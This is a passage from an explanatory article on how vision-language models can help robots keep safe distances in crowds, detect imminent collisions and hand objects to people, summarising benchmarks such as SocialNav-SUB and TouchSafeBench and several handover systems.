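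Such costs can never guarantee a minimum distance. With w at 3 metres, a path straight through a person adds only 3 metres to the path's cost. If the only other route were 4 metres longer, the planner would choose the path through her. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) therefore describes a planner that first rejects every path that comes within a fixed distance of a person's predicted position, then chooses the lowest-cost path from the rest. Because that prediction can be wrong, the safety controller still has to check the measured distance as the robot moves.

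*Social force models* don't search for a path. They treat a walker as if one force pulled it towards its destination and others pushed it away from people and walls:

acceleration = (v_desired − v) / τ + Σ repulsion

The first term brings the velocity v back to the desired velocity over a time of about τ, and each repulsion grows as the gap closes. Helbing and Molnar introduced the model in 1995 to describe pedestrians, so a robot can also use it to predict how people will walk. The calculation is fast, but the forces can cancel out. If someone stands exactly between the robot and its destination, the robot may get stuck in front of her.

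A *learned policy* learns its behaviour from examples or from trial and error in simulation. SCAND is a widely used set of recordings of people driving robots through crowds on a university campus. A policy trained on it can learn habits that nobody has written down as rules. But Cai and colleagues point out that the recordings come from a single city and may reflect how people walk there.

None of these methods represents what people are doing unless an engineer adds that information. A basic cost map treats two friends talking the same way as two strangers waiting for a lift.

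### Giving a VLM a part in navigation

VLMs could supply that missing information. Cai and colleagues describe several ways to connect them to a planner. In a system by Fang and colleagues, ordinary software generates paths that avoid obstacles and people's predicted positions, and draws them on the camera image. A VLM then picks the path that seems most polite. VLM-Social-Nav has the VLM recommend how to move, then adds a term based on that recommendation to the planner's objective function. In NaVILA, the model has more direct control of the robot. It issues commands about where to move, and a separate policy controls the legs.

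The first two designs are safer because they limit the consequences of a VLM mistake. If all the candidate paths are safe, the VLM can at worst choose a rude one. If the planner treats the VLM's advice only as a preference, the fixed minimum distance still applies. NaVILA's commands need a separate check before the robot carries them out.

Delay is another reason to prefer these designs. A robot in a crowd may have to replan about ten times a second, but the planner can reuse the VLM's last answer until a new one arrives. MAction-SocialNav, a small model that Cai and colleagues describe as real-time, processes about 1.5 images a second. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers more than a metre between its answers. That rate is fast enough for recognising a conversation, which lasts for minutes, but far too slow for tracking the gap between a person and the robot.

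A VLM can also miss people who are out of view. Fang and colleagues reported such failures when their model had only the current image. A planner that remembers where people were a moment ago can reduce this problem.

### How well VLMs read a crowd

Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav-SUB*, tested whether VLMs understand such scenes well enough to help. They chose 60 difficult scenes from SCAND, with an average of 6.65 people in each. Every scene was a 2.5-second sequence of ten images from the robot's camera. Software numbered the people and added a map showing their positions from above. The test has 4,968 multiple-choice questions in three groups:

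- 1,317 *spatial* questions, such as whether a person is to the robot's left or in the way of its goal.
- 858 questions about *motion*, such as whether a person ended up closer to the robot.
- 2,793 *social* questions, such as whether the robot is avoiding someone or should yield to them.

At least five of the 153 participants answered the questions for each scene. A model's score is the average share of these participants who gave the same answer as the model. Participants often disagreed, so always choosing the most popular answer scores only 0.74.

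Munje and colleagues also wrote a simple program for comparison. It draws one line from the robot to its goal and another along the person's path. If the lines cross, the program's output is that the person is in the way, that she affects the robot, and that the robot should avoid her.

| | All | Spatial | Motion | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
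| Average person | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Simple rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The best VLM, OpenAI's o4-mini, did slightly better than the average person but worse than the rule-based program. GPT-4o nearly matched the program on spatial questions. The program's lead was largest on social questions, where training on text should help most. It had an advantage because it received people's positions as numbers, while the VLMs had to read them from pictures. But the result also shows that much of the social judgement in these scenes depends on whether two paths cross.

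A further experiment supports this explanation. When Munje and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 the most popular human answers to the spatial and motion questions, its score on whether a person was affecting the robot rose from 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the rules. However, one of the supplied answers, whether the person was in the way, nearly determines the answer to this question. In a follow-up that addressed this problem, the gains were smaller, but the model still improved on every social question. Gemini's mistakes about where people were apparently kept it from applying some of what it had learned about how to treat them.

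Average scores also hide the errors that matter most. O4-mini was asked what the robot was doing in relation to each person in a crowd. For most people, the right answer is that the robot isn't responding to them. The model chose this answer 84% of the time, and only 2.7% of those answers matched none of the human ones. When it answered that the robot was yielding to someone, 57% matched none. That figure is rough because the model gave that answer only about a dozen times, but a robot most needs a model when it has to give way.

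Better understanding also led to somewhat better choices of path. Munje and colleagues marked possible next positions on the image and asked the VLMs to pick one. Without extra information, 36% of o4-mini's choices matched those of the person who had driven the robot. This rose to 46% when the model was given the human answers about the scene. The driver's choice isn't the only acceptable one, so the other choices were not all mistakes.

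These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their scores are a poor guide to what GPT-6 Astra or Gemini Robotics ER 2 can do. The questions are public, so someone choosing a model for a robot can test a current one on them and see whether it does better than the rules. The test also doesn't measure how a robot behaves when people react to it. Munje and colleagues note that VLM-Social-Nav, which does influence a robot's movement, had been tested in only a few controlled situations.

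### Judging danger from one image

In August 2026, Rudas and Kuzmenko tested models' judgement of distance more directly in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* They sorted 1,243 images from a robot's camera into four levels of danger based on Hall's zones. In the 222 high-danger images, someone was so close that the robot had to act at once to avoid a collision or discomfort. They then had three small open models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 and SmolVLM2, assign a level to each image.

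InternVL, SmolVLM and Qwen all performed close to chance, with overall scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) of 0.21 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. Further training on 200 images barely helped. InternVL and SmolVLM recognised almost none of the high-danger images. Qwen recognised about 40% of them on average, and 79% after one round of training with a prompt to reason through visual cues.

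The 79% figure overstates how well this version of Qwen did, because the model also raised many false alarms. A program that labeled every image highly dangerous would catch all of the highly dangerous ones, but only 18% of its warnings would be right. A robot that obeyed such warnings would hardly move, and people nearby would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

Rudas and Kuzmenko also had each model draw a box around the person it was judging. The boxes were no more accurate when the model got the danger level right than when it got it wrong. Even when Qwen correctly identified high danger, its boxes were hardly better than when it missed it. A correct warning therefore didn't show that the model had located the person who was too close.

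Rudas and Kuzmenko tested only models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a robot but far smaller than the leading models, and leave larger ones to future work. They also assigned the danger levels by eye instead of measuring distances, so some labels near the borders between zones may be wrong. Still, every prompt defined the zones, so a missing definition of "too close" can't explain the models' poor results. More likely, the models could not detect how close people were.

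### Which judgements to leave to language

Language helps most when the right distance depends on what people are doing. Suppose two people are standing 1.5 metres apart and the robot wants to get past. With w at 1 metre and σ at 0.6, a path between them adds a penalty of 0.92 metres. Going round them adds 1.2 metres of travel and a penalty of 0.14 metres, 1.34 in total, so the planner sends the robot between them. That is fine if they are waiting for a lift but rude if they are talking. If a VLM recognises the conversation, software can add 2 metres to the penalty for any path between them, and the robot will go round.

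Engineers have written rules that let robots handle conversations without a language model, for example by checking whether people are facing each other. But they would need many more rules for someone on crutches, a parent teaching a child to walk, or a waiter carrying hot soup. A language model's training text describes all of these situations. The model can infer that a person on crutches may be unable to step aside quickly and could fall if startled, so the robot should slow down, leave more room and avoid coming up from behind.

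The VLM should output that judgement as a category, such as "on crutches" or "in conversation", which software matches to a distance and speed tested in advance, as in *SafeHumanoid*. A category should only ever increase the default distance. That way, if the VLM mistakes crutches for an umbrella, the robot still keeps the default distance, and the opposite mistake only makes its route slightly longer.

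Depth sensors or laser scanners should measure the robot's distance from people. GPT-3.5 failed to identify that a vacuuming robot would intrude on people's space, even though its prompt included the distances. A VLM also has to estimate them from an image, which is hard with a single camera even for specialised software. Munje and colleagues checked their tracking software against more accurate data and found that it misplaced people by 0.67 metres on average. The software is accurate enough to tell left from right, but its average error is larger than the full width of the intimate zone.

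The robot also has to connect the category to the right person. If a VLM reports that somebody is on crutches but the software leaves extra space around somebody else, the robot may pass too close to the person on crutches, who cannot easily get out of its way. The tracking software can prevent this by numbering each person in the image, as SocialNav-SUB does, and asking the VLM about one numbered person at a time. The planner can then link each answer to that person's position, which the sensors keep measuring as the person moves.

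## Detecting a collision before it happens

Distance alone doesn't show whether a robot is about to hit someone, because an arm ten centimetres from a guest's shoulder may be moving away from her, while one half a metre away may be about to swing into her. A VLM with camera input could work as a safety monitor if it can distinguish four situations: the robot is moving safely, it is touching furniture or a wall, it is touching a person, or it is about to touch either an object or a person. The monitor must also not raise an alarm at a near miss, when the robot passes close to someone without contact. Near misses happen constantly when a robot clears a dinner table, and stopping at each one would keep it from finishing.

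### A test with known collisions

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) introduced TouchSafeBench, a test of this ability built in a simulator that records every contact exactly. Spot, a four-legged robot about a metre long with a camera on its gripper, shares furnished rooms with a simulated person. It either follows the person around or moves objects in the same space. The test has 2,940 episodes, one for each combination of 49 scenes, two activities, ten random variations and three appearances for the person.

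The researchers gave two tasks to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which has extra training for robotics. Each task used 450 three-frame clips. In the *recognition* task, the model decides whether the robot is moving safely, touching its surroundings or touching the person. In the *warning* task, it decides whether the robot is about to touch its surroundings, about to touch the person, or neither. In each task, each of the three possible answers is the right one for 150 clips. Near misses, in which the centres of the robot and the person come within 1.5 metres of each other without contact, count as safe.

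The main score is the macro-F1. For each answer, *recall* is the share of the matching clips that the model finds, and *precision* is how often the model is right when it gives that answer. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a recall of 80% and a precision of 50%, F1 is about 62%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the three answers, so a model can't score well by being good at only one. A model that called every clip a collision with the person would catch all of those collisions but have a macro-F1 of 17%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

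The best macro-F1 for any model on either task was 56%, while a human expert scored 74% on the same task with the same cameras. The table gives the scores with ordinary colour images, in per cent.

| | Recognition (macro-F1) | Warning (macro-F1) | Alarms at near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, arm and head cameras | 51 | 41 | 77 |
| GPT-5.5, all four cameras | 56 | 48 | 74 |
| GPT-5.5, map only | 37 | 51 | 34 |
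| Gemini 3.1 Pro, arm and head cameras | 47 | 48 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, all four cameras | 51 | 49 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, map only | 39 | 50 | 28 |
| Robotics-ER 1.6, arm and head cameras | 50 | 42 | 34 |
| Robotics-ER 1.6, all four cameras | 46 | 41 | 34 |
| Robotics-ER 1.6, map only | 24 | 40 | 6 |
| Human expert, arm and head cameras | 58 | 60 | 47 |
| Human expert, all four cameras | 74 | 75 | 22 |

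With all four cameras, GPT-5.5 raised an alarm at 74% of near misses and the expert at 22%. Both figures are rough, because the models saw 50 near misses in this condition and the expert probably only 18, but the gap is too large to be chance. A single expert can't show how well people do in general. The expert also worked through the two camera conditions in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the expert's improvement with more cameras.

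A better prompt doesn't seem to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues reworded the questions, swapped the letters that stood for the answers, and asked GPT-5.5 for a single letter with no explanation. None of these changes improved its accuracy significantly.

The warning task also gives little warning. When contact is imminent, the frames come from between 0.67 and 0.17 seconds beforehand. A robot that needs 0.4 seconds to react and brake, like the one in the earlier example, could still hit the person even if the model answered correctly. The models' answers never stop the simulated robot, so the test can't measure how many collisions a monitor would prevent.

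### What depth images and extra cameras add

Adding depth images to the colour ones made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's recognition score, even though each pixel of a depth image records how far away a surface is, which ought to help a model detect contact. With depth images alone, the score fell from 51% to 38%, and with a version that showed depth as colours, it fell to 32%. The coloured version seemed to help with warnings. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's warning score from 48% with ordinary images to 51%, the best in the tests that used cameras on the arm and head. But each score is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so that gain could be chance.

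A depth image gives distances from the camera, but a collision depends on distances from the robot's body. Suppose a chair leg is 40 centimetres to one side of Spot's centre. Spot is half a metre wide, so it clears the leg by 15 centimetres if it walks straight ahead. If it turns in place, its corners sweep out a circle with a radius of 56 centimetres, and one of them can hit the leg. The gripper camera faces forward and may not show the leg. The prompt gave the models the robot's size and the camera's approximate position, but they had no exact way to convert its images into distances from the body.

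The two extra cameras look down on the robot and the person. They helped GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognise contact, especially with the person, where GPT-5.5's F1 rose from 62% to 73%. They didn't help Robotics-ER with ordinary images. Adding cameras can also make a monitor worse. With coloured depth images, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised an alarm at 88% of near misses when it had the extra cameras, up from 62% without them.

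Even the set-up with the fewest cameras includes one on the person's head. People don't usually wear cameras at home, so a robot there would have less visual information.

The map replaces the camera images with a plan of the room that shows the paths of the robot and the person. With the map, GPT-5.5 warned of contact with the person in only 4% of near misses, compared with 48% with the arm and head cameras. Its F1 for these warnings rose from 53% to 61%. But the map made recognition much worse, because two markers close together don't show whether the bodies are touching. The map also used the simulator's exact positions, which a real robot would have to estimate.

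### Why furniture is harder than people

On average across image types, the models recognised 39% of contacts with the person but only 21% of contacts with the surroundings. They correctly warned of 57% of imminent contacts with the person and 34% of those with the surroundings. Contacts with the surroundings can also hurt people, since a robot that bumps a table can tip hot soup onto a guest.

The models' written explanations suggest several causes. Sometimes a model reported that a wall filled the gripper camera's view but discounted this because the robot's body was further back, even though the gripper is part of the robot. Other times, a model called a scene a collision only if one object visibly bent or passed into another, which doesn't happen when a robot leans lightly against a cupboard. In the warning task, about half of the errors on imminent contact with the surroundings were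 false warnings about the person. The models apparently detected the person but missed that the robot was heading for a wall.

The expert also found this hard. With the arm and head cameras, the expert's F1 for recognising contact with the surroundings was 34%, about the same as GPT-5.5's 35%. With all four cameras, the expert reached 60% and GPT-5.5 43%. No camera showed the robot's whole body, and light contact often leaves no visible trace. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from missing evidence. A touch sensor could remove that part, but a better model with the same cameras couldn't. The scores slightly overstate the problem because 22 of the 150 clips of contact with the surroundings also showed contact with the person, and the test accepted only one answer.

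### What robotics training changed

With the arm and head cameras, Robotics-ER raised false alarms at about half as many near misses as the general-purpose models, but its overall warning score was no better than theirs. Its F1 for imminent contact with the person was 42%, against 53% for GPT-5.5 and 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The most likely explanation is that robotics training made the model warn of collisions less often without making it better at telling a collision from a near miss. It would then raise fewer false alarms but also miss more real collisions. Training material in which robots work close to people without incident could have this effect. That is a guess, though, and the three models differ in other ways besides their robotics training.

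### Real people and measured distances

A model might make mistakes with simulated people and furniture that it wouldn't make with real ones. Wang and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5.5 clips from THÖR-MAGNI, a set of recordings in which a wheeled robot moves among people indoors. A motion-capture system had measured everyone's position. The recordings contained no collisions, so the model had to identify when the robot came within 1 metre of a person. For 50 clips, it judged whether the robot was already that close, and for 50 more, whether it soon would be.

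GPT-5.5 was right about the current distance 52% of the time, no better than chance. Its distance estimates had a correlation of only 0.24 with the motion-capture measurements. (A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the true distances, and 0 that they were unrelated.) The robot was more than 2 metres away in 20 frames, and in 6 of these the model estimated that it was within 1 metre.

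GPT-5.5 applied the 1-metre rule correctly to its own estimates in 49 of the 50 clips, but those estimates were wrong, so better reasoning about the rule would not have helped. In the vacuuming example, by contrast, GPT-3.5 had the right distances and drew the wrong conclusion.

GPT-5.5 did better at predicting an approach, getting 66% correct, and its distance estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the measured distances. The frames in this task were half a second apart instead of a tenth, so the robot visibly grew or shifted between them. But GPT-5.5 predicted an approach in 8 of 13 clips where the robot stayed far away. The robot was often out of view in these clips because the camera was on the person's head and turned with it, and GPT-5.5 seems to have treated a missing robot as an approaching one.

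This was a small test, using one model and 100 clips. The people in the recordings could see the robot and walked around it on purpose, so false alarms may be more common in a busy kitchen.

### When nearly every alarm is false

Collisions made up two-thirds of the simulated clips, but in a home or factory they should be extremely rare. This changes what an alarm means. If p is the share of close passes that are real collision courses, r the recall, and f the rate of false alarms on the other passes, then

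share of alarms that are true = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When GPT-5.5 predicted approaches in the real recordings, its recall was 80%, and it raised false alarms at 4 of 12 near misses (33%). If one close pass in 1,000 were a real collision course and the same rates applied, the monitor would raise an average of 0.8 true alarms and 333 false ones per 1,000 passes. About one alarm in 417 would be true.

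The test on real recordings counted approaches to within 1 metre rather than collisions, so the recall may not carry over to collisions. With only twelve near misses, the actual rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 61%. Even at 14%, only about one alarm in 170 would be true.

A person would also struggle with the same numbers. With all four cameras, the expert raised alarms at 22% of near misses. Even if the expert also caught every collision, only about one alarm in 220 would be true. A model could therefore outperform the expert on TouchSafeBench and still not be a useful monitor.

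The monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 1,250 near misses if half of its alarms are to be true at 80% recall. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this standard, an engineer would need to test it on roughly 3,750 near misses and see no false alarms. TouchSafeBench's warning task has 50 near misses, enough to show that these models fail but far too few to show that a future model meets the standard.

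The engineer could accept more false alarms if each one caused little disruption. If an alarm only slows the robot for two seconds, 333 of them add about 11 minutes over 1,000 close passes. But people will probably switch the monitor off if each alarm stops the robot until somebody resets it.

### What newer models can see

Nobody seems to have published TouchSafeBench results for GPT-6 Astra or for Gemini Robotics ER 2. The closest evidence comes from related tests.

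*From Sight to Foresight* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about distance and movement in driving videos and first-person recordings of everyday activities. GPT-6 Astra answered 74% of questions about relative motion correctly. It scored 14 out of 100 for estimates of current distance and 29 for future distance, on a scale that gives more credit for more accurate estimates. The motion and distance scores aren't directly comparable, since the motion questions were multiple choice. Still, GPT-5.5 was similarly better at judging whether the robot in the real recordings was approaching than how far away it was.

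The researchers then trained a much smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on about 31,000 questions with measured answers. Its score for current distance rose from 13 to 57. A version with added depth and motion information, trained to work through the scene in steps, reached 65. Models can evidently learn to judge distance much better than they do from general training alone. But the training questions came from the same kinds of video as the test, and the improved model had a small lead or none on other researchers' tests.

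Vision is also where current models fail most on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly every time. Visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with text.

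Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, so it doesn't measure the error rate on ordinary scenes. A safety monitor still needs to be consistently accurate. If it checks the scene once a second and is right 97% of the time, it makes nearly two mistakes a minute.

Models do even worse on some other visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes counting separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of its 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96%. Spotting whether a gripper is touching a table edge is a different task from counting regions, but both can depend on close inspection of small details.

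### Letting geometry measure the risk

Wang and colleagues propose a system in which separate software would calculate the risk of contact from the robot's shape, and the language model would explain and check the result. They did not build this system or compare the VLMs with a geometric method, so their results show that the models need help but not how much a geometric method would help.

The calculation itself is standard. The robot's joint angles give the position of every part of its body. Depth sensors or laser scanners locate the surfaces around it, and a calibrated transformation puts both in the same coordinates. Software then finds the smallest gap between the robot and each surface and how fast that gap is shrinking. If the speed stays constant,

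time to contact = gap / closing speed

Suppose Spot is walking straight towards someone and their centres are 1.4 metres apart. Subtracting half of Spot's length and half of the person's 50-centimetre width leaves a gap of 0.65 metres. If the gap shrinks by half a metre per second, they will touch in 1.3 seconds. If Spot is already moving away at the same distance, they will not touch, so the software raises no alarm. It can distinguish this near miss from a collision course without any knowledge of people, as long as nobody changes direction.

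*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) provides some evidence that geometry predicts contact better than a robot's own planner does. The study tested six simulated agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. In the usual version of the test, 39% to 57% of the agents' successful trips included contact with a wall or furniture. The researchers scored several signals on how well they predicted a collision in the next three steps, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Depth measurements scored 0.76 to 0.83 in the main set of buildings. The agents' own outputs, such as how strongly they preferred one move to another, scored 0.30 to 0.67.

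A simple guard based on this finding blocks any forward step that would leave less than 5 centimetres of clearance, or that repeats a step on which the robot got stuck. It then turns the robot towards a clear path. When obstacles stopped the robots instead of letting them slide past, the guard cut the number of steps that caused contact by 62% to 98%, and more trips succeeded. Its calculations took 8.5 milliseconds per step.

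The geometric check still missed many collisions. With the guard, one agent completed 39% of its trips without any contact, up from 29% without it. That rose to 61% when the guard used a perfect map instead of depth measurements. The buildings contained no moving people, and Pham and colleagues did not test the guard on a physical robot.

GPT-5.5 would have classified nearly all the real recordings correctly if it had received the right distances, but so would one line of code that compares each distance with 1 metre. The language model is more useful for questions that distance doesn't settle. For example, a guest on course to touch the arm in 1.3 seconds may be stepping back without looking, in which case the robot should speak as well as stop, or she may be leaning in to read a label and about to straighten up. In the navigation test described earlier, Gemini 2.0 answered social questions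 better once it had correct information about where people were, which suggests that it can help to use geometry to detect collisions and the model to interpret what people are doing.

A VLM can also check the measurements. Depth cameras often miss glass, so the geometry may show an open path where the colour image shows a glass door. The model can then send the robot a request to slow down. As with the distance limits, it should only be able to make the robot more cautious, and never cancel a stop triggered by the geometry.

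The rule is hardest to apply when contact is the purpose of the movement. If a guest reaches for a cup in the robot's gripper, the robot can correctly predict from the shrinking gap that they will touch, but if it always stopped short of contact, it could never give her the cup.

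## Handing objects to a person

During a handover, the robot's force limits protect the person from its arm but not from the object. If the gripper opens too early and drops a pan of hot soup in the person's lap, the robot has not exceeded any limit on speed, distance or force. Some other part of the robot therefore has to make sure it releases the object correctly.

*Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on robots that give and take objects. It divides a handover into two phases, before and after the receiver first touches the object. In the first, the partners agree on the exchange, and the giver grasps the object, approaches and presents it. In the second, they share the weight until the giver lets go and withdraws. The review draws on Strabala and colleagues (2013), who pointed out that two people also settle what to pass, when and where as they approach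 and reach.

Language models can help most with deciding what to hand over. After the first touch, the most important decisions are when to let go and how much force to use. These must be made quickly, since handovers between people last about half a second on average, according to *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (2023).

### Agreeing on the exchange

The agent and the person first need to agree on what to pass. In *Intent-Handover* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2025), 30 people sat in front of three objects and either named one ("I want scissors") or said what they wanted to do ("I want to cut paper"). A vision-language model correctly identified both the object and the part the person would hold in 88% of 150 trials. It failed mostly when several objects fitted the request.

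A robot can use a person's gaze to work out which of several similar objects they want. Chen, Avula and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects*, tested this on 50 cluttered scenes, many with two versions of the same thing, such as a red flashlight and a blue one. Their system chose correctly 48% of the time when given only the object's name, 83% with gaze alone, and 96% with both.

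The test understated how useful language can be, because outside the test a person who wanted the red flashlight would probably say so. It also made gaze easier to read, because participants looked at a picture of the scene on a monitor and the researchers had measured where each person's head was. At a dinner table, people turn their heads and look at each other, so a robot would probably read their gaze less well.

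The partners also need to agree on when to hand over the object. People show that they are ready to receive something by looking at it, turning towards the giver and holding out a hand. Ortenzi and colleagues report that people reach for the object sooner when a robot uses gaze as well. A robot that holds out a cup to someone who is looking the other way should wait or speak.

### Choosing which part to leave free

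The robot's grip limits how the person can take the object. If the robot holds a screwdriver by the handle, the person has to take it by the shaft and turn it around before using it. To choose a good grip, the robot must know what the person will do next and where they will need to hold the object. People have written a lot about how to hold tools, so a language model should be good at this.

*LLM-Handover* (Tulbure, Zurbrügg and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with OpenAI models. The system receives a colour image with depth and a sentence that names the tool and the task. The language model describes how the person will do the task, lists the object's parts, and decides which one the person should hold. A vision model marks the parts in the image, and the language model checks the result for mistakes, such as a hammer marked with a handle but no head. A grasp planner then proposes grips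 that the robot's two fingers could manage. The language model uses the position and size of each part to pick the grip that leaves the person's part free.

On a real robot arm, the system succeeded in 83% of 75 handovers of 12 kinds of household item, without training on these tasks. It succeeded in 60% of the 15 handovers with unusual tasks, such as opening a jar with a spoon.

Fourteen people then compared LLM-Handover with GraspGPT, an earlier method that also uses a language model to choose grips. Twelve (86%) preferred LLM-Handover. When the task was to drive a screw, 36% of participants had to change their grip on the screwdriver after GraspGPT's handovers, and none did after LLM-Handover's. For stirring with a spoon, 71% had to change their grip with GraspGPT and 21% with LLM-Handover.

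The exception was the mug, which LLM-Handover held upside down while offering the person its handle. Two people had to change their grip, compared with one for GraspGPT. A difference of one person means little, but the fault is serious. The software turned each object so that the part meant for the person pointed towards them, but it never checked which way was up. A language model could surely have supplied the information that a mug of coffee must stay upright, but the program never prompted it for this.

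Tests of the separate steps show that the language model helped most by identifying which part of the object to leave free for the person. Fairly simple geometry can do much of the rest. On the team's own set of images, the full system chose a good grip 79% of the time. When the researchers replaced the model's final choice with a simple rule that keeps the gripper away from the person's part, the system still chose a good grip 74% of the time. With parts marked by hand, the model chose well 98% of the time, but only 80% without information about which part the person needed.

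The person can also say which part of the object they or the robot should hold. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the share of suitable grips rose from 76% to 92% when the request included this.

### Bringing the object to the hand

To approach and present an object, the giver must choose where and when to hand it over. People usually exchange objects about halfway between them, and Ortenzi and colleagues note that the receiver often starts to reach while the giver is still reaching. A movement that makes the giver's intention clear helps the receiver do this. The object's weight seems to change how long the exchange takes but not where it happens.

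Intent-Handover calculates the meeting point from the person's body. A camera finds her shoulders, elbow and wrist, and the software places the object straight in front of her at a distance of

r = √(upper arm² + forearm²)

The agent should hold the object out at the distance from the person's shoulder to her wrist when her elbow bends at a right angle, a comfortable position for most people. If her upper arm is 31 centimetres long and her forearm is 25, the object should arrive about 40 centimetres in front of her torso. A simple geometric formula gives this distance, so the language model doesn't need to have learned it from text.

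LLM-Handover made no such calculation. It took every object to the same fixed spot regardless of where the person's hand was, which participants found unnatural when they tried to reach for something. Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues (2026) present GENESIS-Handover, a system that follows the hand, in *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection*. Two of LLM-Handover's developers also worked on it.

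GENESIS-Handover accounts for the different ways people can hold the same tool. Someone may grip a hammer near the end of its handle to hit hard, or further up for more control. A language model writes descriptions of different grips, and an image generator draws a hand using the object with each one. Software then estimates the hand's three-dimensional shape from each picture and fits a model of the real object to the pictured one. This produces a set of possible positions for the object relative to a hand.

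When the robot reaches the person, its camera records how she is holding her hand. The software compares the joints of her hand, J, with those of each generated hand i:

Dᵢ = Σₖ ‖Jₖ(live) − Jₖ(i)‖²

The robot chooses the picture with the smallest D. As her hand moves, the robot keeps adjusting the object to keep it in the chosen position relative to the hand.

Twelve people used GENESIS-Handover and an older method from the same laboratory, with 60 handovers per method. Ten of the twelve thought GENESIS-Handover showed a better understanding of the task (p = 0.039). People could use the object without any adjustment in 16 of its handovers, compared with 6 for the older method. Handovers that needed a big adjustment fell from 21 to 11. Despite this clear improvement, people still had to adjust their grip, or could not use the object at all, in 44 of the 60 handovers with GENESIS-Handover.

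Ratings of timing, predictability, and safety and comfort did not differ significantly. A difference in these ratings was very unlikely because the same software planned and carried out the arm's movements in both cases. Better knowledge of how people hold tools made the objects easier to use, but it is not yet known whether it also makes a handover safer.

GENESIS-Handover also presented the mug upside down, because it had no rule about gravity either. Its camera was mounted on the robot and could see the person's hand in only 37 of 85 recorded cases at the moment of handover, when the gripper was closest to the hand.

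Intent-Handover tries to prevent contact between hand and gripper in advance. It predicts how the person will hold the object and gives each possible robot grip a cost:

A = cos θ − d

θ is the angle between the gripper's direction of approach and the direction in which the predicted hand points, and d is the distance between the gripper and the hand. The cost is lowest when the gripper approaches from the side opposite the hand and stays far from it. Like the cost maps used in navigation, this cost does not guarantee a minimum gap, so a separate check has to enforce one. If d is in metres and the two directions are at right angles, 10 centimetres of extra clearance lowers the cost no more than turning the gripper by about 6 degrees.

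The 30 participants tried the full system and three reduced versions, and rated each from 1 to 7. When the robot ignored which part of the object the person needed, its competence rating fell from 5.8 to 5.0 and its reliability rating from 5.6 to 5.3, but people did not think it was less well-intentioned. When it ignored the clearance between hand and gripper, perceived safety fell from 6.1 to 4.7, but comfort hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people moved their hands to make up for the awkward approach. When the robot ignored both, perceived safety fell to 3.9, and comfort fell as well.

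People can therefore find a robot competent and still feel unsafe around it, so competence and perceived safety need separate questions. Neither rating measures how often the gripper touched somebody, and a study of this size is too small to establish the rate of a rare injury.

### How people share the weight

Once both partners hold the object, the main problem is how much force each should use. Chan, Parker and colleagues (2012), in *Grip forces and load forces in handovers*, had 18 people pass weighted objects to each other in pairs while sensors measured each person's grip force and share of the weight. The giver's grip loosened roughly in proportion to the weight the receiver took over, except when one of them was carrying very little.

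*A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers* describes a final phase of the handover in which the giver still grips the object after the receiver has taken its weight. Chan and colleagues concluded that the giver is responsible for the object's safety and the receiver sets the pace.

They later built a controller on this principle for a PR2 robot, described in *A human-inspired object handover controller*. A simple version of such a rule is

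grip = k × load + c

The load is the weight that the robot still carries, k allows for how slippery the object is, and c is the small grip force that remains when the person has taken all the weight. Suppose, for illustration, that a full cup weighs 4 newtons and the coefficient of friction between finger and cup is 0.5. Two fingers must then each press with at least 4 newtons to keep the cup from slipping. With k at 1.5 and c at 1 newton, each finger presses with 7 newtons at first, 4 when the person has taken half the weight, and 1 when she has taken all of it. The robot then needs some further sign that it can open its fingers completely.

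However, weight is a late signal. According to *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications* (2023), the receiver's grip becomes stronger than the giver's before people feel the weight shift. A robot with a force sensor in its wrist cannot detect this change, because the opposing forces from the person's fingers cancel out when she squeezes the cup. The sensor registers almost nothing until she lifts or pulls, so a firm grip is hard to distinguish from a light touch.

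### Simple release rules and how they fail

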